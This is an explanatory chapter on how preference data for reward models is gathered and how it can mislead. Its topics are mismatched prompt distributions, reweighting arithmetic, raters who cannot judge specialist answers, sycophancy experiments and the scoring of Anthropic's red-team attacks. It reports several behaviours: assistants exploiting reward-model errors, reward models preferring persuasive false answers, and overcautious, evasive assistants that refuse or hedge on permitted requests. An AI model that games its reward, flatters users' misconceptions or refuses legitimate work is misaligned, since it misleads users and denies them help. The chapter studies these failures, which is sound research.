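Each comparison adjusts the reward model's scores for one prompt and, to a lesser extent, for similar prompts. Thousands of comparisons correct its mistakes on common kinds of request, but on rare kinds it has to extrapolate from the others. Suppose workers who ask for holiday ideas usually prefer the longer of two answers. A programmer who wants one line of code fixed may prefer the shorter answer, but a reward model trained on little code may still give the longer one a higher score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also gives length as an example of something a reward model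 may learn to use to predict preference.

Statisticians call this mismatch covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes between training and use while the right judgment for each input stays the same. It is a separate problem from hidden context, because even if every worker judged perfectly, the reward model would have little data on requests that workers rarely make.

### Three uses of prompts

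A developer needs prompts for the comparisons, for reinforcement learning and for testing, and these can come from different places.

The reward model's scores are most reliable on prompts like those in the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to score highly on a separate set of prompts. If that set contains a lot of code and the comparisons contain very little, much of the assistant's training relies on the least reliable scores. A developer won't discover this by testing the reward model on more prompts from the workers who wrote the comparison prompts, because those will also contain very little code.

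OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data and all the prompts for its reinforcement learning. The main test used prompts from other customers. A mismatch between customers' and contractors' prompts could therefore do little harm in this case, though OpenAI's tests didn't cover people outside its customer base.

Adding prompts for reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily help if the reward model stays the same. In a trial described in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adding 5 million new prompts covering mathematics, coding, creative writing and other tasks didn't improve the results. The researchers attributed this partly to the reward model, whose scores didn't reliably separate real improvements from responses that exploited its errors. They then selected prompts on which the scores were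 low, because the reward model was harder to exploit on these.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons, mostly from casual conversation, and people use the finished assistant mainly for coding and writing. All the figures are invented.

| Kind of prompt | Share of comparisons | Share of real use | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 70% | 20% | 75% |
| Coding | 10% | 40% | 60% |
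| Writing | 20% | 40% | 70% |

Accuracy here means how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response that the person preferred. Overall accuracy is the average over the kinds of prompt, weighted by how common each one is:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_k s_k a_k$$

Here s_k is the share of prompts of kind k, and a_k is the accuracy on them. With the dataset's own shares, overall accuracy is 0.7 × 75 + 0.1 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = 72.5%. With the shares from real use, it is 0.2 × 75 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.4 × 70 = 67%. Guessing would give 50%, so the same reward model's advantage over guessing is about a quarter smaller in real use.

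Differences of this size between kinds of prompt are realistic. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can pick, from several responses in different styles, the one that fits the prompt. One of the strongest models it lists was right 73.1% of the time on chat, 67.7% on writing and 65.9% on reasoning. These gaps don't show that the model had too little training data for writing and reasoning, because some kinds of prompt may be harder to judge.

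The example also assumes that the reward model is as accurate on users' coding prompts as on workers'. If workers ask for textbook exercises while users paste in long, broken programs, the model's accuracy in use could fall below 67%.

### Giving rare prompts more weight

If the developer knows how people use the assistant, it can make each comparison count in proportion to how underrepresented its kind of prompt is:

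$$w_k = \frac{\text{share of real use}}{\text{share of comparisons}}$$

Each coding comparison gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, each writing comparison 2, and each chat comparison about 0.29. In training, the developer multiplies each comparison's penalty, −ln P, by its weight. The 1,000 coding comparisons then count as 4,000, the 2,000 writing comparisons as 4,000, and the 7,000 chat comparisons as 2,000, the same proportions as in real use.

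But 1,000 comparisons counted four times don't contain as much information as 4,000 different ones. If one rater chose carelessly, that mistake now counts four times too. A standard formula estimates how much information is left:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{n}{\text{average of } w^2}$$

The sums run over all the comparisons, and the second form applies because the weights average 1. The average squared weight is 0.7 × 0.29² + 0.1 × 4² + 0.2 × 2², or about 2.46, so the 10,000 comparisons are about as informative as 4,070 drawn directly from real use. This rule of thumb applies to estimates of averages, such as the reward model's accuracy. It doesn't predict how good the retrained model will be.

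Weighting is most clearly useful in testing. The developer could apply the same weights to the dataset's own test and get the 67% figure without new data, though with a wider margin of error.

Weighting the training data helps when the reward model has to apply one rule to all prompts. Suppose it could learn only a single preference about length, and the longer response won 70% of chat comparisons, 30% of coding comparisons and half of writing comparisons. Without weights, the longer response would win 62% of the time, and the best-fitting score gap would be ln(62/38), or 0.49 in its favour. With weights, it would win 46% of the time, and the gap would be 0.16 in favour of the shorter response. A real reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can learn one rule for chat and another for code. Weighting would then change less, and the main problem would be having only 1,000 coding comparisons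 to learn from.

*Tulu 3* (2024) offers some evidence that there is no good substitute for new prompts. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. Adding comparisons with new prompts improved results, but reusing prompts with different responses didn't necessarily bring significant gains.

Weights also can't help with a kind of prompt that the dataset lacks, because there are no comparisons to weight. And they correct only for the categories the developer has thought to count. If the coding comparisons are all about one programming language, weighting them four times as heavily won't teach the reward model about any other.

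### When the responses change too

The assistant's responses also change during reinforcement learning, so the reward model may face unfamiliar responses as well as unfamiliar prompts. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, separate the two effects. They imagine a perfect judge who gives every response a score between 0 and 1, and call the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution L. When people use the assistant, the reward model's estimate of its average score can be wrong by at most

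$$C_{\text{prompt}} \times C_{\text{policy}} \times \sqrt{L}$$

C_prompt is the square root of the average squared weight, so in the example it is √2.46, or about 1.57. C_policy measures how far the assistant's responses have moved from those in the comparisons, on the prompt where they have moved most. It equals 1 if they haven't moved.

If √L is 0.10, the new mix of prompts alone raises the limit to 0.157, and a C_policy of 2 raises it further to 0.31. These are worst cases, and the actual error may be much smaller. A developer can't calculate L from comparisons because nobody observes the perfect judge's scores. But the formula shows that the two kinds of change can compound, and that collecting comparisons closer to real use can lower the limit.

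Some methods update the reward model instead of reweighting its data. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes one that keeps adapting the reward model to the assistant's latest responses during reinforcement learning. In the paper's test, the assistant learned faster and did better on a separate evaluation. That test was about changing responses, so it doesn't show how well the method would work with a new mix of prompts.

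### InstructGPT against FLAN and T0

OpenAI compared InstructGPT with two versions of GPT-3 that it had fine-tuned, one on FLAN and one on T0. FLAN and T0 are public collections of language tasks, such as classification and question answering, with instructions added. Contractors judged the models' responses to customers' prompts against those of a baseline, GPT-3 fine-tuned only on contractors' example answers.

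| Model | Training data | Win rate against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Example answers and comparisons, on contractors' and customers' prompts | 73.4% |
| FLAN version | About 1 million examples from public tasks | 29.8% |
| T0 version | About 1 million examples from public tasks | 26.8% |

In direct comparisons, contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* offers two explanations. Public collections favour tasks that a computer can grade, which were only a small part of what customers wanted. It is also hard to make such collections as varied as real users' requests.

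The 73.4% can't be attributed to the prompts alone, because InstructGPT was also trained with a reward model and reinforcement learning, while the other two models only learned to imitate example answers. The baseline is a closer comparison because it also learned only by imitation. It beat both of those models about 70% of the time with roughly 13,000 training prompts, but its example answers came from contractors and probably differed in style and length from those in the public collections.

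Contractors wrote 89% of the baseline's prompts, so the result is evidence against using standard research tasks as a stand-in for customers' requests, but not against using prompts written by workers. If anything, it suggests that people asked to invent varied tasks can come fairly close to what customers want.

Training on customers' prompts also made InstructGPT initially do worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into reinforcement learning reduced these declines but didn't eliminate all of them.

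### PRISM's rankings changed with the subject

PRISM's three conversation types allow a cleaner comparison because the same people judged the same models under different instructions. Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models on 6,669 opening prompts from participants who completed equal numbers of each type. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones. Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

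One possible reason is that models are more likely to refuse controversial questions. Across all the responses, participants gave lower scores to refusals and, to a lesser extent, to responses with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". A model that often declined to take sides would therefore be marked down more in conversations about abortion than in those about recipes. But features like these explained only about 6% of the variation in scores.

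The rankings varied with participants' region as well as the subject. Mistral-7B, for example, ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall.

Kirk and colleagues also applied their ranking method to votes from Chatbot Arena. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in the Arena, while Zephyr-7B and some other open models did significantly better. They suggested that the results might differ because the Arena's prompts lean towards coding and other tasks, because PRISM's participants are more diverse, or because payment affected participants' choices. PRISM's limit of 50 words per response may also have hurt models that do best with longer responses.

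These rankings cover existing models, and nobody trained an assistant on each conversation type to compare the results. The rankings do show that the preferred model can depend on the kind of prompt, and a reward model learns from the same sort of judgments.

### Reward models on unfamiliar prompts

The effect of mismatched prompts is easiest to see in a task where the labels can't be wrong. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) trained a reward model on arithmetic puzzles whose answers a program can check, then used it to pick one of several generated answers to each puzzle. The reward model did almost as well as the program's check on puzzles like those in training, but fell much further behind on unfamiliar ones, especially when there were more answers to choose from. Human preferences are less clear-cut than arithmetic, so the gap may not be the same size in preference data.

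*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports a similar problem with preference data. Strong models trained on a weaker model's judgments could look successful on new examples from the same dataset and still fail on other datasets. Limiting how far training could change the strong model's internal representations improved its results on those other datasets. However, the datasets differed in more than their prompts, so prompts may not be the only cause of the failures.

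*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are unpublished user messages collected in the same way as WildChat. The original RewardBench reused prompts from existing tests. Leading reward models scored at least 20 percentage points lower on the new test. However, the new test also requires a model to pick the one correct response out of four instead of two, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%, and it covers some harder skills, such as following very precise instructions. Because of these other changes, it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the unfamiliar prompts.

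A second experiment by Malik and colleagues comes closer to testing the mismatch. They trained an assistant by reinforcement learning on prompts from the Tülu 3 preference data, using a different reward model each time. Some reward models were trained on that same preference data, some on a collection called Skywork, and some on both. The table covers the reward models built on the same starting model as the assistant, except three trained on deliberately reversed preferences.

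| Reward model's training data | Reward model's score on RewardBench 2 | Assistant's average on nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu (six models) | 49.8–60.0 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu and Skywork (one model) | 67.9 | 60.4 |
| Skywork only (two models) | 65.6 and 66.7 | 58.5 and 57.0 |

The assistant scored 54.1 before this training, so all nine reward models improved it. The two trained only on Skywork scored higher on the benchmark than any trained only on Tülu, but they produced weaker assistants. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the reward models' training prompts and those used in reinforcement learning. However, the Skywork data also has different responses and labels, and two models are a small sample.

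Differences in accuracy also had little effect when the prompts matched. Reward models whose scores ranged from 49.8 to 67.9 produced assistants within about a point of each other. The fall from 72.5% to 67% in the worked example might therefore make little difference to the finished assistant, but it could matter a lot if the errors fall mostly on requests the assistant gets very often.

### Experiments that vary only the source

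No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to isolate the effect of replacing workers' prompts with users' prompts, though several come close in one respect.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure on four prompt collections, with responses from the same pool of 30 models and a language model as the judge. Their methods for choosing which responses to compare worked well across the collections. However, the collections differed in size, and the experiment didn't compare workers' prompts with users' prompts.

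*AIR* (2025) replaced its prompts with those from another dataset, kept the other settings the same, and compared six ways of having a language model judge responses. The method that had worked best on the original prompts still gave the best average result. A developer's choice of judging method may therefore not depend much on the source of the prompts, although the quality of the resulting assistant still might.

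Large datasets built from real conversations don't show what a prompt mismatch does to the trained model either. HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang et al.) takes its general and science prompts from WildChat and its programming and multilingual prompts from ShareGPT, so the effect of the prompt source can't be separated from the effect of the task.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) shows how a cleaner test could work, although it varied the information given to raters, not the source of the prompts. The same raters judged three sets of comparisons with a similar mix of tasks. Before the judging, the researchers trained a reward model on each set and confirmed that the results differed by no more than 0.6 points, so they could be more confident that later differences came from the extra information.

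In a similar test of prompt source, researchers could have the same third-party raters judge responses to equal numbers of workers' and users' prompts, with the same models writing the responses, and train a reward model on each set. Users would then judge responses to a separate group of prompts they had written, and the researchers would check which reward model better predicted their choices. This would measure the effect of the prompts alone. Testing whether raters judge better when they wrote the prompt would require another group, in which workers judged responses to their own prompts.

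### What carries over to rare prompts

An assistant can apply some of what it learns from one kind of request to others, so a mismatch need not ruin it. Code and languages other than English were a tiny part of InstructGPT's fine-tuning data, yet OpenAI found that the model could answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages. GPT-3 could do these things too, but it needed more careful prompting. OpenAI suggested that InstructGPT had learned to follow instructions in general and could apply this to knowledge from its original training.

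The evidence is limited to examples. OpenAI didn't measure how often InstructGPT succeeded, and it chose the published prompts to illustrate particular behaviours. In one example, the model's explanation of a piece of code wasn't quite correct. The model also often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

Other behaviour carried over less well. OpenAI blamed InstructGPT's acceptance of false premises on a shortage of prompts containing them in its training data, and expected that deliberately collecting difficult examples would greatly reduce the problem. InstructGPT also hedged too much when asked simple questions, such as what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin. OpenAI suspected that this was instead because it had told contractors to reward humility about what the model knew. More prompts judged under the same instructions might only have reinforced the habit.

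## Prompts that raters cannot judge

Some prompts are scarce in preference data because raters couldn't have judged the responses. Suppose a tenant with a broken boiler asks whether she can stop paying rent until it's fixed. One response says she can, and the other warns that she could lose her home. Both are fluent and polite, so a rater who doesn't know housing law has little basis for choosing between them.

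A third-party rater who receives this prompt can skip it, look up the law or guess. A paid worker who writes their own prompts might never ask the question, because they would then have to judge the answers. Both designs can therefore lose specialist prompts, either because raters skip the collected ones or because workers never write them.

### How skipping changes the mix

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 prompts from real use and raters skip the ones they can't judge. All the figures are invented.

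| Kind of prompt | Prompts collected | Share raters keep | Prompts left | Share of the final data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 98% | 588 | 71.9% |
| Moderately technical | 300 | 70% | 210 | 25.7% |
| Specialist | 100 | 20% | 20 | 2.4% |
| All | 1,000 | 81.8% | 818 | 100% |

The specialist share falls from 10% to 2.4%, even though the developer started with a perfect sample of real use. If paid workers wrote 818 prompts of their own and 1% were specialist, their set would have about eight specialist prompts, compared with 20 in the collected set. The size of that gap depends on how often raters skip specialist prompts. If raters had kept only eight of the 100 collected, the two sets would have had the same share.

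If the labelling software records each skip, the developer knows that raters skipped 80 specialist prompts, still has the text, and can look for someone able to judge them. But a worker who thinks of a legal question and asks about pasta instead leaves no record of the legal question. The developer would have to compare the workers' prompts with user traffic to notice that about 74 specialist prompts are missing, and even then wouldn't know what they were.

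Giving the surviving specialist prompts about four times the weight would restore their share to 10%. But the 20 that survived out of the original 100 are probably the ones closest to what the raters already knew, so the reward model would still learn little about the other 80.

Guessing is harder to detect than skipping. Suppose each of 100 specialist prompts has one correct and one incorrect response, and raters pick the correct one 90% of the time on the 20 prompts they understand. If they guess at random on the other 80, the correct response wins 18 + 40 = 58 times. The best-fitting score gap shrinks from ln(90/10), or 2.2, to ln(58/42), or 0.32. If the incorrect response is often more polished, and raters pick the correct one only 40% of the time on those 80 prompts, it wins 18 + 32 = 50 times and the gap disappears. When raters guess, specialist prompts make up about 11% of the data,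 with no recorded skips among them.

### What raters are told to do

OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise for, according to a footnote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. This may partly explain why the data contained so little code and non-English text, though customers may also have sent few such prompts. Contractors sometimes used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they didn't speak. A translation would show them whether a response did what the customer had asked, but perhaps not whether it read naturally.

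Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, seven had a master's degree and none had a doctorate. Their degrees don't show which subjects they could judge, but the guidelines sometimes required specialist knowledge. In the final evaluations, contractors could prefer a much more helpful response that was slightly less truthful, except in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law. To apply this rule, contractors had to recognise errors in medical or legal answers and decide how serious they were.

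*Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) let raters who didn't know a topic either do some light research or skip the task. The missing knowledge needn't be academic. Lambert's example is a request for a conversation between Harry Potter and Hermione, which would be hard to judge for someone who has never heard of them. Raters recorded their preferences on a scale from 1 to 8 and had to choose 4 or 5 if they thought two responses were tied. A rater who couldn't tell which response was better, but didn't skip the task, would therefore still record a slight preference.

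### Do workers avoid subjects they can't judge?

Workers may avoid writing prompts whose answers they cannot judge, but this is an inference. It is plausible because answers on a difficult subject take longer to check, and a worker paid per task earns less per hour if they spend ten minutes reading about housing law. About 80% of Anthropic's data came from Mechanical Turk, where Bai and colleagues found it harder to encourage very high-quality conversations than on sites that make it easy to pay by the hour.

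Some evidence also goes against the idea. Some of Anthropic's workers often chose difficult subjects, and experienced ones may have moved towards esoteric conversations. Early prompts may also have been simple for another reason. Wang and colleagues describe the prompts in Anthropic's data and Open Assistant as typically simple and limited in variety, and attribute this to the limited abilities of language models at the time. Workers may have known enough to judge harder tasks but seen no point in giving them to a model that would fail.

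An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning workers to two groups, with the same pay and the same model. One group would write prompts and judge the responses, and the other would write prompts for somebody else to judge. If the first group wrote fewer specialist prompts, having to judge the responses would be the likely reason.

Workers can ask about things they don't understand, as ordinary users often do, but they may then miss errors in the answers. They can judge answers to factual questions most reliably when they already know the answer, but a real user who knew it would have little reason to ask.

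### When the better-looking answer wins

Anthropic told its workers to reward honest responses but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. Bai and colleagues report that workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work, and call these probably among the simplest possible "lies" to debunk. A worker only had to click on the link, so this failure has little to do with expertise. Workers who didn't check links probably didn't check claims about subjects like tax law either.

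A reward model can make a similar mistake. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on pairs of responses, one of which researchers had marked as better. In one pair, someone asks how US presidential elections work. In the response marked as better, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a Google search. In the other, it claims to have found the answer on a government website, then says that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 votes. There are actually 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 votes. The reward model strongly preferred the inaccurate answer.

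This was the worst of three cases in which the reward model was confidently wrong. In each, one response admitted ignorance and the other was thorough but misleading. Overall, the reward model chose the marked response 86% of the time. Anthropic's researchers had written the misleading answer themselves, while the reward model had learned only from responses written by models, so the unfamiliar style may partly explain the error. The case therefore doesn't prove that workers had taught the reward model to score polish above accuracy. A worker who wanted an explanation might also have found both responses useless.

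*Style Over Substance* (2023) compared crowdworkers with experts more directly. When crowdworkers judged accuracy, short answers with several major factual errors received an Elo rating of 955 and short correct answers received 963, which means the correct answer would win only about 51% of the time. The experts were good at finding factual errors, though they missed some. Both groups struggled to notice spelling and grammar mistakes. When judging helpfulness, the experts preferred longer answers more strongly than the crowdworkers did, so subject expertise evidently doesn't remove every bias that a reward model might learn.

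### An experiment with 266 misconceptions

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether people can recognise a false answer when it is well written and they can't look anything up. They collected 266 common misconceptions, about half of them from an existing test of truthfulness and a podcast about health fads. GPT-4 suggested the rest, which one of the researchers checked with help from web searches and GPT-4. Some of the statements may still be true.

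The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on how likely Anthropic's Claude 2 rated each one to be true. The easiest level includes the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum, and the hardest includes the belief that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational.

In each prompt, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. An assistant model wrote one response that corrected the user and explained why, and another that argued convincingly for the false belief. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, giving 1,330 comparisons. The workers saw only the prompt and the responses, and the researchers told them not to check facts elsewhere.

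The crowdworkers tended to prefer the truthful response, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The researchers deliberately made the test difficult by generating 4,096 false responses for each misconception and using a reward model to pick the most convincing one. They did not select the truthful responses this way. An ordinary assistant's mistakes would usually be less persuasive.

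These crowdworkers were third parties who hadn't stated the beliefs themselves, and Sharma and colleagues expected this to make their judgments more reliable. A user who holds the misconception may judge less reliably. Their analysis of 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, where workers judged their own conversations, gives this some support. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response a worker chose. Workers also tended to prefer more truthful responses, although GPT-4 judged truthfulness and may have missed some errors.

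The reward model used to train Claude 2 had learned partly from human judgments, and it made similar mistakes. When the truthful response was only a short remark such as "I don't think that's right", it scored the false response higher 95% of the time. It usually scored a full correction higher than a false response, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false one higher 45% of the time.

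Errors like these can affect which responses an assistant learns to give. In another test, the researchers took 4,096 responses from a model instructed to mislead and used a reward model to select the highest-scoring one. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model selected a false response about 75% of the time. A perfect judge that picked a truthful response whenever there was one would have selected a false one about 25% of the time.

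Hiring more crowdworkers helps only if each is right more than half the time. If five people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of choosing the correct response, the majority will be right about 68% of the time. If a shared misconception lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 32% of the time.

### Specialists who judge other people's prompts

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues matched prompts to people who could judge them. Raters needed a relevant degree for science prompts, software engineering experience for code prompts, and fluency in the language for non-English prompts. These three groups make up 54% of the dataset.

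In the example of 1,000 prompts, suppose the developer sends the 80 skipped specialist prompts to suitable experts, who can judge 60 of them. The final data would contain 80 specialist prompts out of 878, or about 9.1%, close to their share of real use. But somebody has to recognise which prompts need an expert. A general rater may confidently answer a short, plain question such as "Can I take these two tablets together?" without realising that it needs a pharmacist.

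Reward models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of whether a model can identify the better response. These scores were about 10 percentage points above the best previously reported. The specialists may have contributed to the improvement, but so may the dataset's varied prompts, its use of several raters for each pair and its strict filtering. To measure the specialists' contribution, researchers would have to compare their judgments with those of general raters on the same prompts.

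The filtering may remove some of the benefit, because it kept only the three judgments that agreed most. If four programmers miss a subtle bug and the fifth finds it, the fifth judgment is the most likely to be removed. After filtering, Wang and colleagues found almost the same agreement for general prompts (a weighted kappa of 0.896), science (0.894) and code (0.897), but raters could also agree because they overlooked the same error.

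### Specialists who write their own prompts

Developers can also ask specialists to write prompts in their own fields and judge the responses. The specialists know what they asked for and whether the answer is correct, so the main reason for avoiding technical subjects no longer applies. The professionals OpenAI paid to create data for GPT-6 Astra may have worked this way.

Specialists may not ask the questions that other people ask them. A pharmacist might name two drugs and ask how one affects the breakdown of the other, while a patient might ask whether it's all right to have wine with "the white ones". Answering the patient requires the same knowledge, but the assistant also has to work out which drug they mean and explain the danger in ordinary words. A dataset written by pharmacists could contain plenty of pharmacology and very few questions like the patient's. Professionals who bring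 tasks from their own work would provide realistic examples of professional use, but not of what patients ask.

When specialists judge responses to prompts collected from patients, the prompts keep the patient's wording, but the specialist has to guess at the patient's circumstances. A developer could ask the patient which explanation they understood and the pharmacist which one was safe. The two judgments are about different things, so combining them into a single choice would discard useful information.

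### Time, search and help from other models

For some prompts, raters need time to check answers more than specialist training. Wang and colleagues encouraged raters to search the internet, for example to check facts, but didn't allow them to use language models. Anthropic's workers could have found the broken links with a few clicks, and a web search would settle many of the misconceptions that Sharma and colleagues used. Searching is less useful when raters must decide whether a long program will fail under unusual conditions, because there may be no page that answers the question.

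Checking also makes each comparison more expensive. If a rater normally takes two minutes over a comparison and research adds eight, the same budget pays for a fifth as many. A developer might therefore reserve research for prompts where a wrong answer could do serious harm, or where the first raters say they are unsure.

Another language model could point out possible errors for the rater to check, but the rater may accept its suggestions too readily. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers' answers on a deliberately ambiguous task moved towards a language model's suggestions, an effect known as anchoring. The crowdworkers were labelling subjective material instead of choosing between responses, so the effect on preference data could differ. The study does not establish whether experts would be more willing to reject a bad suggestion.

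Suppose a rater working alone picks the correct response 60% of the time, while an AI helper is right 80% of the time. A rater who always follows the helper will also be right 80% of the time, but the dataset then records the helper's judgments, and the rater adds cost without catching any of the helper's errors. The helper is more useful if it points to something the rater can check, such as the line of a program that fails or the paragraph of a statute that contradicts the answer.

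Wang and colleagues point out that if a model replaces the human raters altogether, its accuracy limits the quality of the dataset. GPT-4, which judged the responses in two earlier datasets, chose the response marked as better on RewardBench only 86% of the time, and it tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it. In 2025, Wang and colleagues also knew of no evidence on how well a model acting as a specialist judges responses compared with a human specialist.

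### When models know more than the specialists

Comparisons may become harder even before a model surpasses its raters. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model predicted workers' choices less accurately when both responses had high scores. They suggested that good responses are harder to tell apart, that the training data contained few of them, and that two high scores are usually close together. The last two explanations concern the reward model and the data, so the result doesn't show that workers could no longer judge which response was better.

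A specialist can sometimes check work they couldn't have produced. A programmer may be able to test a solution they would never have thought of, and a mathematician can follow a proof one step at a time. Checking is harder when the result depends on thousands of steps or on evidence that takes years to appear. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives a simpler example, summarising a book, which people find hard to evaluate directly. A rater who hasn't read the book can tell whether the summary is clear but not whether it leaves out an important character.

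The experiment on misconceptions simulates this situation by giving raters less information than they would need to be sure. Its researchers could count the raters' mistakes because they had a list of claims they believed to be false. When no human knows the right answer, researchers can't measure the error rate this way. They can still test raters and AI helpers on problems with known answers, but they must then assume the results also hold for harder problems.

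Even if an assistant knew more housing law than any lawyer, the correct answer wouldn't always determine which response to prefer. The tenant couldn't verify the assistant's account of the law by comparing two well-written answers, but she would know whether she understood the explanation and whether she was willing to risk losing her home over a boiler.

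## Red-teamers who score their own attacks

Anthropic's red-team workers, like its helpfulness workers, wrote their own prompts and judged the responses, but the red-teamers were trying to make the assistant behave badly. A red-teamer knows best what an attack was meant to do, but may also want to believe it worked.

Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks from 324 workers in the United States between November 2021 and June 2022. Of these workers, 307 came from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks.

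### Two labels from one attack

Before each conversation, the worker wrote a short description of how they planned to attack. They chose their own subject and then talked to the assistant, usually for one to four turns. At each turn they saw two responses and picked the more harmful one, which stayed in the conversation. At the end, they rated how successful they had been at making the assistant say something bad, from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful").

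Anthropic trained its reward model on the red-teamers' choices between responses. Bai and colleagues had about 44,000 of these comparisons. The red-teamers also rated each of their attacks as a whole, and Anthropic used these ratings to compare how easily different assistants could be provoked.

Comparisons rank two responses by harm but don't measure how harmful either one is. In an attack that fails completely, a worker may make several choices, picking the slightly less careful of two polite refusals, and later rate the attack 0. If both responses are vile, the worker still only picks the worse one, though the self-rating may be 4.

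Self-ratings give an absolute score, but one worker's 3 may be another's 2. *Constitutional AI* (2022) notes this problem when describing a language model that Anthropic trained to predict the self-rating from a whole conversation. The ratings came from a version of the task with one response per turn. The researchers used the predictions to track several assistants during training, averaging them over 256 responses to each of 64 red-team prompts.

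The two kinds of label can also rank assistants differently. A red-teamer has no success to report against an assistant that refuses everything, but that assistant can still lose when its responses are compared with others. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested three assistants, one of which had a reward model trained without helpfulness data. That assistant appeared the least harmful of the three on the predicted self-ratings. But it became evasive with further training and did worse when workers compared its responses with other models', because they were instructed to mark down evasive answers when both responses were harmless.

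### Did larger assistants become safer?

Ganguli and colleagues tested four kinds of assistant, each in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts):

- a language model that saw one example conversation before responding
- a language model that saw 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant
- a version of the second assistant that generated 16 candidate responses, from which the reward model picked the two least harmful
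- an assistant trained by reinforcement learning to score well with the reward model.

Workers were assigned to assistants at random and weren't told which one they were attacking. They reported success in about 35% of all attacks.

The researchers also scored every response in a conversation with the reward model and used the lowest score as a second measure of the attack. The two measures gave similar results on some points but not on the effect of size.

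| | Reward model's score | Workers' self-ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 14 example conversations instead of one | Little difference | No visible difference |
| Picking the least harmful of 16 candidates | Safer | Safer |
| Larger assistants trained by reinforcement learning | Safer as size increased | No clear trend |

The scores in the last row are good partly because reinforcement learning had trained these assistants to raise the reward model's score. Ganguli and colleagues say in a footnote that they expected low harmfulness by this measure "by design". The scores would also rise if a larger assistant were better at exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The scores for picking from 16 candidates have the same problem, though workers also found those assistants hard to attack. Ganguli and colleagues thought this was because the assistants tended to evade difficult requests.

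The assistants weren't trained to lower the self-ratings, so these ratings are a more independent check. Random assignment also helps, because a worker who always rates generously will raise the average for every assistant they attack, which keeps the comparison between assistants roughly fair. But if workers start counting small lapses as successes when an assistant is hard to provoke, the ratings could hide a real improvement in the larger assistants.

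Across the whole dataset, conversations that workers rated as more successful tended to get lower scores from the reward model. But the scores varied widely among attacks with the same self-rating, so neither measure can replace the other.

### Three strangers read the conversation

To see whether other people agreed with the attackers' judgments, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read each of 1,000 attack conversations and rate the attack's success on the scale the attackers had used. Half of the attacks were on the 52-billion-parameter assistant prompted with 14 examples, and half were on the assistant of the same size trained by reinforcement learning.

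The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P_o is how often two raters gave the same rating, averaged over all pairs of raters. P_e is how often they would agree if they assigned ratings at random, using each rating as often as the group did overall. As with the weighted kappa for HelpSteer2, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

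| Who rated | Ratings compared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| Attacker and three reviewers | Success (3 or 4) or failure (0 to 2) | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers only | Success or failure | 0.55 |

The first figure looks especially low because Fleiss's kappa treats ratings of 3 and 4 as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 0 and 4. Reducing the ratings to success or failure removes the smaller differences.

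The other two figures are easier to understand as percentages of agreement. Suppose raters call 35% of attacks successful. Two people rating at random would both say "success" 0.35² of the time and both say "failure" 0.65² of the time, so they would agree on 54.5% of attacks. A kappa of 0.49 then means agreement on about 77% of attacks (0.545 + 0.49 × 0.455), and a kappa of 0.55 means about 80%.

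The attacker and three reviewers form six pairs, three of which include the attacker. If pairs of reviewers agree 80% of the time and all six pairs average 77%, an attacker and a reviewer must agree about 74% of the time. Attackers therefore agreed with reviewers slightly less often than reviewers agreed with one another, but most of the disagreement would have remained without the attackers' scores.

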